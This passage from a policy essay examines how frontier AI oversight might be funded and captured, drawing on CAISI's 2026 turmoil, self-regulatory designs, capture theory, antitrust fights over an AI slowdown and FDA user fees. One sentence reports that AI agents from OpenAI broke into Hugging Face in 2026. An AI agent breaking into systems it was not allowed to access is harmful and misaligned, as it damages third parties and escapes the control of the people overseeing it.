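Supporters of this design want to avoid what happened at CAISI. The ruling did not change CAISI's position, because it was never an independent agency, but it put formerly independent regulators in a similar one. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISI then had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST doubled as its acting director.

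By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

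ABC News reports that critics fear the centre will change or suppress findings in deference to the technology industry. If they are right, political control would be a route to capture, since a company could get a weaker test by persuading the White House. Others told ABC News that working closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Gadinis draws a different lesson from Thomas. Any supervised SRO would still answer to a federal official whom the president could dismiss, so Gadinis proposes an independent body that only writes standards, with separate auditors to check that companies follow them. The precedent is accounting, where the profession set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The committee operated like a club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters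 became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and began drawing their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments only. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

This history also shows a limit to Gadinis's argument, because the accountants gave up control only when a public regulator forced them to. An AI standards body that began as a club of developers might need the same pressure, and the US agencies that could apply it now answer to the president.

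Thomas's plan has a similar weakness. Every rule needs the supervisor's approval, so a president who wanted no AI rules could tell the supervisor to block whatever the governors proposed, even though the president could not dismiss the governors. Thomas would limit this by requiring the supervisor to give reasons, restricting the subjects on which it could edit rules, and allowing companies to challenge it in court. These safeguards would help a board resist arbitrary changes, but they would help less if the supervisor refused to approve anything.

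The courts might not respect the board's independence either. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, formally a private non-profit, as federal officers and struck down part of their protection against dismissal. The SEC appoints that board, whereas the SRO's own members and governors would choose Thomas's board. This difference might protect the members of Thomas's board, but no court has ruled on such a body for AI.

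Even if the insulation worked, a private board would answer to fewer people. Voters can replace a president who weakens AI testing, but not the governors of an SRO, and in Thomas's plan the industry governors could block candidates for the independent seats. Members of Congress can demand an explanation when CAISI stops publishing its reports, and have power over its budget. The US Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, does not cover a private body like FINRA. Gadinis also cites OpenAI, whose non-profit board was supposed to check its chief executive but gave way when it tried to.

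The choice between public and private control therefore depends on whether presidential interference or gradual company influence seems the greater danger. A president can change or silence a public agency almost at once, though people outside the government will usually notice. A private board is harder to change quickly, but companies can influence it over years in ways that are harder to see. The US experience of 2026 gives some reason to fear presidential interference more. It does not show that companies should hold seats on a private board, since a body like the one Gadinis proposes could have only independent members.

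### The narrower claim that survives

After these replies, a weaker claim remains. A body that tests US frontier models needs several times more money than Congress has given CAISI, and if Congress will not provide it from taxes, a compulsory charge on the industry is a reasonable substitute. The testers also need frequent technical contact with developers, whose engineers know how they trained a model and where its safeguards are weak. But the charge could fund a public agency as easily as an SRO, and the testers can have this contact without company directors on the board. The claim also does not justify voluntary contributions, which a company could stop after an unwelcome finding.

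The claim about money would be wrong if Congress gave CAISI something like $84 million a year for several years and CAISI filled its technical posts at salaries near the federal ceiling. Industry money will also look unnecessary, at least at the UK institute's scale, if that institute keeps its researchers and its early access to models until 2029/30 without relying on company resources. If many of its researchers leave for the companies, Thomas's $1 million benchmark will look more realistic.

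The claim about consultation would be wrong if testers with a legal right to inspect models, but little help from developers, found dangerous abilities as early as testers who worked alongside the companies. And even if industry money does pay for better tests, the public would be worse off if that money also made the body so lenient that the harm from weak decisions outweighed the benefit of the extra testing.

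## The case that paid-for oversight becomes lenient

In September 2026, as the leading developers moved towards overseeing themselves, several prominent people objected. Two of them wrote for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning US think tank. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, argued in *Financial Crises Teach Us…* (2026) that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He feared a system that would benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the institute, responded in *Fear Itself* (2026) to Dario Amodei's call for developers to slow down voluntarily, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed. She agreed that the risks were real, but wanted democratic oversight with a place for workers and civil society.

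Stan reports that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that weak regulation could be as harmful as none, because it would make the industry's existing behaviour look legitimate. Gillian Hadfield, then affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that relying too heavily on self-regulation fails to hold AI companies accountable to democratic demands.

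Economists, political scientists and lawyers have described several ways in which oversight can soften. Most of them do not require anyone to be corrupt.

### Fear of losing the fees

Suppose four developers each pay a quarter of a testing body's $100 million budget, which supports about 285 people at IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee. The testers then find ambiguous evidence that one developer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The body can hold the model for another month of tests, or accept the developer's assurance that its safeguards will work.

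If the developer resigns over the delay, the body loses $25 million, enough to pay about 71 people. The body's managers know this without the company mentioning it. If they allow the release and the model later causes harm, the victims will probably not be dues payers. A single lenient decision may do little damage, but the same pressure affects every doubtful case.

The Tech Trenches newsletter article on Hassabis's plan, *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, argues that industry funding gives companies a say in how much obstruction the regulator can sustain. In 2024, FINRA got $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion operating revenue from regulatory charges on its member firms. That averages at most about $320,000 for each of its more than 3,000 firms, though large firms pay far more. An AI body with four main payers would be much more vulnerable to losing one.

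The article also cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. Tuch found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none punished for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. This suggests that FINRA overlooked misconduct in that work, but it does not show that the dues were the cause, since nobody knows how many bankers broke the rules.

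A clearer case is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a now-abolished regulator of US savings banks. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes it as seemingly trying to attract fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation. The agency let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital so that the bank looked healthier than it was.

If funding made a frontier AI oversight body lenient, the body would excuse ambiguous results from its largest contributors but delay models with similar results from developers that paid little or nothing. With only a few major releases a year, this pattern would be hard to establish statistically, so internal messages linking a decision to the budget would be better evidence.

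### Keeping quiet about what the tests found

A legislature creates a regulator because it cannot inspect companies itself, so it cannot easily tell when the regulator leaves out something it found. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper whose journal version appeared in 1991. In the working paper's model, Congress pays the costs of a monopoly that is either naturally cheap or naturally expensive to run, and only the firm knows which.

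An agency that investigates a firm's true costs sometimes finds proof of them and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and tell Congress that it found nothing. A low-cost firm benefits when the agency does this, because Congress then has to pay it as if it might be a high-cost one. The firm can keep the extra money, which economists call a rent, or use some of it to reward the agency. The reward is usually a future job, a personal favour or a promise not to criticise the agency in public, and cash bribes are uncommon.

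Let Φ (phi) be the rent, and suppose the firm must spend 1 + λ (lambda) dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. The extra λ is lost because bribery is risky and favours are often worth less to the recipient than they cost. The firm can therefore offer the agency a benefit worth at most Φ/(1 + λ). To keep the agency honest, Congress must make reporting the proof worth at least Φ/(1 + λ) more to the agency than staying silent.

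If the rent is $30 million and λ is 0.5, the firm can offer the agency up to $20 million, so Congress must offer the agency a reward of the same size. If half of firms are low-cost and the agency finds proof half the time, Congress will pay the reward in a quarter of cases, or $5 million on average. Congress could also reduce the rent by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs. A rent of $15 million would require a reward of $10 million, but the firm would have less reason to cut its costs.

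The possibility of collusion therefore harms the public even if nobody colludes. Other interest groups do not necessarily help. In the model, people can only pay the agency to withhold information, so consumers who would benefit from disclosure have no influence, however well they organise.

For an AI overseer, the proof would be a test result showing a dangerous ability, and the rent would be the value of releasing the model on time. If a month's delay would cost a developer $300 million, at the same λ it could offer favours worth up to $200 million. That is more than twice what IFP thinks CAISI needs for a year, and no legislature would pay testers rewards that large.

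Many testers might also expect to work for the developers later. J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense quoted by Laffont and Tirole, warned that officers who were too strict with contractors could damage their chances of a second career. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models an agency whose experts come and go while the firm and the policymaker stay.

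Laffont and Tirole's model fits AI imperfectly, because they assume that the agency either has proof or has nothing. AI tests often produce partial evidence, which makes silence easier, since a tester can call a worrying result inconclusive without lying. If testers were keeping quiet, the body would report few problems, and outsiders would often find unreported ones soon after release. A second, independent tester would make silence harder to secure, because the developer would have to influence both.

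### The ageing of an agency

A regulator may also start strict and become lenient later. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) describes a life cycle of US regulatory commissions. A crisis or a long-running abuse creates public demand for a law. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with better lawyers. The public then assumes the law has solved the problem and loses interest, as do many of the legislators who supported it. The commission is left dealing mainly with the industry, and comes to value settled procedures and good relations. In old age it mostly protects existing arrangements, and legislators see little reason to give it more money.

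Weingast (1978) tentatively rejected the life-cycle theory after testing its predictions about how Congress would fund agencies against those of other theories. In Weingast's alternative, producers dominate an agency when voters stop caring about its work, and the agency can recover when they start caring again, so age alone does not make it lenient.

An AI overseer could help to distinguish these theories. The crisis came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under Bernstein's theory, a body founded soon afterwards would publish most of its critical findings in its early years, even if incidents continued after that. Under Weingast's theory, another serious incident would make it strict again. SAFA might never have a strict early stage, because the companies it would oversee are founding it without legislation.

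### More paper than outsiders can read

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a problem that can arise even when officials are determined to resist the industry. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a draft rule, and nothing limits how much anyone can send. Companies with large technical and legal staffs therefore submit long comments, hold meetings, send follow-up memos and threaten to sue.

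Reading industry submissions costs money. Suppose four developers each submit 600 pages on a draft rule for testing models' hacking abilities. At 20 pages an hour, a university group would need 120 hours to read them once. Three rounds of this length would take nine working weeks. Public-interest groups also have to explain to donors why the work matters, which becomes harder as the arguments become more technical, and some groups drop out.

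The agency is then left with comments only from the side most likely to sue. Its staff will not accept every request, but they will probably concede some points. Under time pressure, even committed officials may be relieved if the industry drafts the rule. Wagner thinks this can happen without any company intending it, since each may just be protecting itself by sending too much information.

Wagner's main examples are US pollution rules, but frontier AI seems at least as vulnerable, because much of the information is secret as well as technical. A private body like SAFA would have no legal duty to answer comments, but it would still depend on the companies' test results and safety documents. The warning signs would be fewer independent groups taking part in each new rule, and final rules that differ from the drafts mostly in ways the developers requested. AI could ease or worsen the problem,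 since it makes long submissions less work to write and to read.

### Sharing the industry's outlook

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to see the world as its people do. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture. Kwak identifies three reasons why officials may adopt a company's views:

- **Identity.** They see the company's people as members of their own group. In experiments that sorted people into groups by trivial criteria, participants gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less.
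- **Status.** They defer to people of higher standing, even on matters unrelated to the reason for that standing. In one experiment, players whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random.
- **Relationships.** They belong to the same social circles, for example because their children attend the same schools.

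Kwak applies this to US bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. Moving from an agency to a bank was so normal that officials could easily imagine themselves in the lobbyists' place. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive mistook a bank regulator for one of the bureau's staff, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

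All three mechanisms could be strong in frontier AI. The UK institute's senior researchers include former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a junior tester might hesitate to contradict a Nobel laureate like Hassabis. Kwak suggests that regulators' motives can help them resist these pressures, since people often join the US Environmental Protection Agency to protect the environment. Many AI testers similarly choose the job because they worry about AI. But the companies' own safety researchers share that worry, so testers may see them as colleagues and trust them too readily.

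Cultural capture is hard to prove, because officials can nearly always give a plausible reason for their views, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. An AI overseer could test for it by giving two groups of reviewers the same results, with the developer's name removed for one group. If the reviewers who knew the name were consistently more lenient towards the leading companies, that would be evidence of bias.

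### What better design can and cannot prevent

Supporters of industry funding can answer part of this case. A compulsory levy like Thomas's would stop a developer from withholding its share after an unwelcome finding, though the companies could still lobby together for a lower rate. A supervisor can also tighten its control of a lenient SRO, though SAFA would have no such supervisor. According to Cato Institute (2026), Congress expanded the SEC's powers over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their performance had become clear.

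If public money replaced the fees, companies could still lobby the politicians who set the budget and donate to their campaigns. Laffont and Tirole admit that their model oversimplifies by assuming a Congress devoted to the public good. According to *Governing AI Without Agencies*, recent court rulings have also weakened US agencies, and self-regulation is likely to be a main form of AI governance in the near term. Critics should therefore compare an industry-funded body with the public agency that Congress would actually create, which might be weak.

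Kwak's history of bank regulation partly supports this reply. Banks' fees funded the Office of Thrift Supervision and the regulator of national banks, while the Federal Reserve funded itself from its own earnings and Congress set the SEC's budget. All four relaxed important rules before the crisis, so fees cannot be the whole explanation. But Kwak considers the Office of Thrift Supervision perhaps the worst offender, and it was competing for fee-paying institutions.

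Regulators also cannot avoid some dependence on the industry's knowledge. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study based on confidential interviews about financial regulation, points out that firms know more than their regulators, so the two must deal with each other often. Tech Trenches replies that a public body could hire the companies' engineers, pay them with public money and write its own secret tests from the start. This would end its dependence on dues and company-designed tests, but the engineers might still sympathise with their former colleagues.

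Wagner's remedies would help with one-sided advice, whoever pays for the oversight body. Courts could defer less to a rule if only one side had actively helped write it, and the government could appoint an advocate for groups that could not afford to participate. An agency could also set rival companies against each other, so that each exposes weaknesses in the others' claims. This might work in frontier AI when developers disagree, for example about open models, but not when all of them would benefit from an easier test.

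## The case that the rules will protect the largest companies

Other critics fear entry-barrier capture, in which an overseer shaped by the largest developers is strict in ways that smaller rivals cannot afford.

### Why firms might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and uses it for its own benefit. The state can do things for firms that they cannot do for themselves, such as barring new competitors. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter its market.

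One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. A truck running between stations competed with the railway, while one bringing crops to a single station gave it business. Stigler found that states tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less.

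The public seldom stops such rules, because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule raises the profits of four AI developers by $100 million each and costs 200 million users $3 each. The users lose $600 million in total, while the developers gain $400 million. But an hour of a user's time spent studying the rule is worth more than $3, while each developer could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still come out ahead.

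Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, refined the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's regulator wants political support from customers as well as from the industry. Let p be the price, π (pi) the industry's profit, and M the regulator's support, which falls when p rises and grows when π rises. The regulator raises the price until the support gained from extra profit equals the support lost from angry customers:

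M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, and M_p is the change in support when the price goes up by a dollar. At the price a monopolist would choose, a small increase adds nothing to profit (dπ/dp is zero) but still annoys customers. The regulator therefore sets a lower price, and the industry gets only part of what it wants.

Peltzman's version of Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that established AI developers would win some protection from competition, but not a closed market. Stigler also observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. AI start-ups are therefore likely to get exemptions, whether or not the exemptions are good for safety.

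Capture theory does not fit every case. In 1978 Congress began phasing out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market, although most large airlines opposed the change.

### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Suppose one developer spends $5 billion a year on training models and another spends $50 million. An overseer requires both to run the same safety tests, hire an auditor and file the same reports. This costs each company $10 million a year, enough to pay for ten engineers at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each. That equals 0.2% of the larger company's training spending and 20% of the smaller one's.

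How the overseer is funded can widen the gap. The table adds either flat dues of $25 million per member or a 0.1% levy on computing. For simplicity, the calculation treats all training money as spent on computing.

| Arrangement | Developer spending $5 billion | Developer spending $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work only | $10 million (0.2%) | $10 million (20%) |
| Compliance work and flat dues | $35 million (0.7%) | $35 million (70%) |
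| Compliance work and a 0.1% levy | $15 million (0.3%) | $10.05 million (20.1%) |
| 0.1% levy, with small developers exempt from the compliance work | $15 million (0.3%) | $50,000 (0.1%) |

Flat dues would probably drive smaller companies out of the market. A proportional levy would avoid that, but small developers would still face the compliance work, which is by far the larger burden for them and which only an exemption would address.

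Exempting smaller companies shifts the problem to those just above the threshold. If the rules apply to every company that spends more than T, and compliance costs C, the largest share of spending that any company must devote to compliance is C/T. With a threshold of $1 billion, the figure in one branch of Anthropic's proposed test, a $10 million compliance cost is at most 1% of spending. With a threshold of $100 million, it could reach 10%, and a growing company might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

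The larger company may welcome the rule even though it also has to pay to comply. If compliance costs it $10 million a year but keeps away a rival that would have taken $50 million in profit, the company gains from the rule. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

### Who accuses the AI companies of this

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to a few dominant companies writing the rules for AI and also deciding how fast the technology advances. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but called this arrangement a cartel.

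Gomez's first precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital, so it gave official status to three rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were three, though Gomez leaves out that the SEC had recognised several more in between and that mergers had brought the number back down. Companies paid the firms to rate their bonds, and the firms gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The case shows that a closed market and lenient judgements can go together. It applies most directly to AI auditors, since SAFA would decide what qualifications they need.

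The second precedent is a 1985 European antitrust exemption for car manufacturers. They had argued that they needed to control who could sell and service their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

People with less to gain than a competitor have made similar charges. *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (Information Age, 2026) reports the view of Zack Kass, who also called coordinated safety efforts "a very hard problem". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption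 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The heads of Nvidia and Meta have opposed the plans for partly different reasons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang mainly disputes the danger. The Straits Times reports that he called the predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and said they had no basis in science. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, writes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part" of an AI version of the oil producers' cartel.

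Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the most specific worry, which is that they could be subject to rules they had no part in writing. SAFA, for example, would decide which models need evaluation, but would at first leave out most open-source developers. Even in Thomas's more public design, companies deploying open-weight models would answer to the government supervisor and have no place in the SRO. Huang published a letter supporting open-weight models in July. According to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, Cohere joined the letter and Anthropic was the only leading AI company that did not.

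The definition of "frontier" would matter more to open-weight developers than the size of any fee. Suppose an overseer requires developers of frontier models to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but an open-weight developer cannot comply, however much it spends, because users already have copies.

### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

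In the essay of 12 September, Amodei acknowledged that talks between rivals about slowing down might break antitrust law, and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies made their agreement largely in public, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals the day he published them. They also say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object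 to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs face a legal difficulty because US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade but not from holding the same opinion. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Four executives praising the same idea on one day may not be enough. Joint work on a standards body might help the plaintiffs if that work included terms for slowing down.

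The suit also concerns the harm a slowdown might do to the leading companies' subscribers, whereas Gomez fears harm to their rivals. If the leaders slowed down, rivals outside the agreement would gain time to catch up. A slowdown would hurt those rivals only if the leaders could impose it on them, for example through a standard that governments made compulsory.

An exemption could matter more to excluded rivals, because it might take away their chance to sue. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings, learned that a US fire-safety association might add plastic conduit to its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. The code was voluntary, but many state and local governments wrote it into law. A plastic-conduit maker, Indian Head,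 sued and won, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel makers' campaign as protected lobbying.

Most antitrust experts on a panel assembled by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption for AI. For *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, the Chamber asked them whether AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate releases need special protection. The most common answer was that they do not, but that guidance would help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can give advisory opinions.

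One respondent warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a professional society of engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. At least one respondent would accept an exemption, fearing that informal coordination would gradually spread. The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously, so readers cannot check whether any of them advise AI companies.

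Supporters of a waiver answer that legal uncertainty prevents useful work. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models already released. Antitrust concerns may discourage the companies from testing each other's unreleased models, where a warning would be most useful. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The government is also updating its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

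Congress seems unlikely to grant a broad exemption soon. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a ruse but also suggests how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Thomas's interim plan, the voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, would exempt its members from antitrust liability without a new law.

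### How far the replies go

Defenders can point out that nearly all the plans spare small developers. Anthropic, Google and Hassabis each proposed a threshold, and Thomas's levy would rise with spending on computing. This answers the concern well for start-ups, but less well for a company like Cohere, which may be large enough to fall under the rules and too small to influence them.

A threshold also has to be updated. As computing gets cheaper, a limit of 10²⁶ operations will catch smaller and smaller companies unless someone raises it. Whoever controls the limit decides who bears the costs and, in an SRO, who votes. Thomas accepts that established companies would want to set the limit to their own advantage, and so gives the decision to the government supervisor. SAFA would have no such supervisor. Thomas would also include start-ups that train frontier-scale models, because exempt companies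 have no say and membership costs little compared with the computing.

The critics also have commercial interests. Cohere sells AI to banks and defence ministries and presents itself as an alternative to the American companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere agreed in April to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined company at about $20 billion. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all sizes and would lose business if rules slowed model development. Meta competes directly with SAFA's founders. Their objections could still be right, but these interests are a reason to examine the rules themselves rather than who complains about them.

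### Telling a protective rule from a justified one

The truck limits in Texas and Louisiana suggest testing whether a rule varies with the harm it is meant to prevent or with the competition that established companies face. A 10,000-pound load does the same damage to a road whether the truck serves one railway station or two. The limit depended on whether the truck competed with the railway, so road safety could not explain it.

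The same comparison applies to open and closed AI models that perform alike on tests of dangerous abilities. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model is justified if evaluators find that the model gives serious help with biological weapons once users strip out its safeguards, because an open release is then more dangerous than one the developer can switch off. If the rule also covers open models that give no such help, it keeps out competitors without making anyone safer.

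As a cheaper alternative to private audits, Thomas suggests that the government test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. If that would catch the same dangers, and the founding companies still insisted on private audits, their motives would look doubtful.

The drafting record can also help reveal capture. In the conduit case, one of the association's own expert panels had approved the plastic product before the steel makers packed the meeting to reverse that decision. If an AI body published its engineers' advice beside each final rule, outsiders could spot a similar reversal. If the founders propose a rule they already follow, that is weaker evidence of capture. Such a rule costs them almost nothing and a newcomer the full amount, but they may have adopted the practice because it works.

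Economists could also check whether many developers stop their training runs just short of the threshold. If so, the cost of crossing it would probably be holding them back. With so few companies near the frontier, such a pattern might take years to appear, and a developer might also stop there because it had run out of money for computing.

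## What drug user fees did to the FDA's decisions

Researchers have studied the FDA's funding more than that of almost any other regulator. Drug companies' fees paid for 7% of its drug-review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). When an approved drug proves dangerous, the FDA adds a warning to its label, and in the worst cases the company withdraws it from sale. Researchers have used records of these warnings and withdrawals to study whether the fees, and the deadlines that came with them, made the FDA less careful.

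### What companies pay and what they get

Before Congress passed the user-fee law, PDUFA, in 1992, the FDA had no binding time limit for reviewing a new drug. Companies wanted to start selling their drugs sooner, and patients' groups, especially AIDS activists, wanted to get treatments sooner. The fees paid for more reviewers, and new deadlines were meant to give both groups faster decisions.

In the 2025 financial year, companies paid $4,310,002 for each application with clinical data and $403,889 for each eligible drug already on the market. The yearly fees on approved drugs bring in 80% of fee revenue, so PDUFA now works more like a levy on established manufacturers than a price for each decision.

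The fees do not reward the FDA for approving drugs. A formula in the law sets a revenue target for each year, and the FDA divides it among the payers it expects. It set the 2025 yearly charge per product by dividing about $1.183 billion by 2,929 products. One more approval would lower the next year's charge slightly and leave the FDA's income much the same. Companies pay the application fee when they apply, whatever the FDA decides. The FDA pools the fees, so no reviewer's salary depends on one applicant.

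The pressure comes mainly from the deadlines. The FDA aims to complete 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within 10 months, and 90% of priority reviews, for drugs that may greatly improve on existing treatments, within six months. Both periods start when the FDA formally files an application, about two months after it arrives. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting the drug.

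*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why these goals matter so much to the FDA. If the agency missed them, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff. A late decision is obvious at once, but the harm from a hurried one may take years to appear and may never be traced to the review.

Every five years, when the fee law is renewed, the FDA and the industry set out the agency's goals in a commitment letter. The current letter has 42 goals for timely review and more than 250 other commitments, such as pilot programmes and public reports.

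### Why the companies' share kept rising

Congress meant the fees to add to public money, and the law includes conditions, known as triggers, to stop them from replacing it. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists three conditions that must be met each year before the agency can collect and spend fees. Congress must name the fee amount in a spending law. The FDA's overall appropriation for salaries and expenses and the public money it spends on drug reviews must also each at least match their 1997 levels, adjusted for inflation.

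In 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $287.6 million of public money on drug reviews. It spent $399.0 million of public money and $1,360 million in fees, so companies paid 77% of the total, up from about half in 2008.

The trigger protects an amount of public money rather than a share of the budget. In 2025 public spending on drug reviews was about 39% above the inflation-adjusted 1997 level, but fees had grown much faster. The FDA spent $292 million in fees over PDUFA's first five years, less than a quarter of what it spent in 2025 alone. If Congress had cut public money to the legal minimum in 2025 and fees had stayed the same, the companies' share would have reached 83%.

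The trigger can also hurt the rest of the FDA. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that agency staff worried that a House budget bill for 2026 might force the FDA to cut work that fees do not fund in order to keep public spending on drug reviews above the minimum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had described a similar imbalance in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). Drug review was taking a growing share of the FDA's resources, leaving a smaller share for its other duties.

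### How much faster reviews became

The studies agree that reviews got faster. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs, and attributes the improvement since 1992 directly to PDUFA.

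*Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found that review times were already falling before PDUFA. The average fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002, and the paper's statistical model attributed only about two-thirds of that decline, or nearly seven months, to the law.

Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) reports a much larger change. In its sample, reviews of standard drugs averaged 43 months for drugs submitted before the fees began and 19 months for those submitted afterwards. But the sample includes only drugs that the FDA approved from 1992 onwards. Drugs submitted before the fees and still awaiting a decision in 1992 were more likely to be slow cases, so the 43-month figure probably overstates how long a typical review used to take.

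### Approvals just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined new drugs that companies had submitted to the FDA since January 1993. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with those it approved at other times. About 14% of the 97 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with about 3% of the 216 others.

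The FDA objected immediately. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA's economists, led by Clark Nardinelli, then wrote to the journal to point out errors in the data, including approval times that did not match the FDA's records.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

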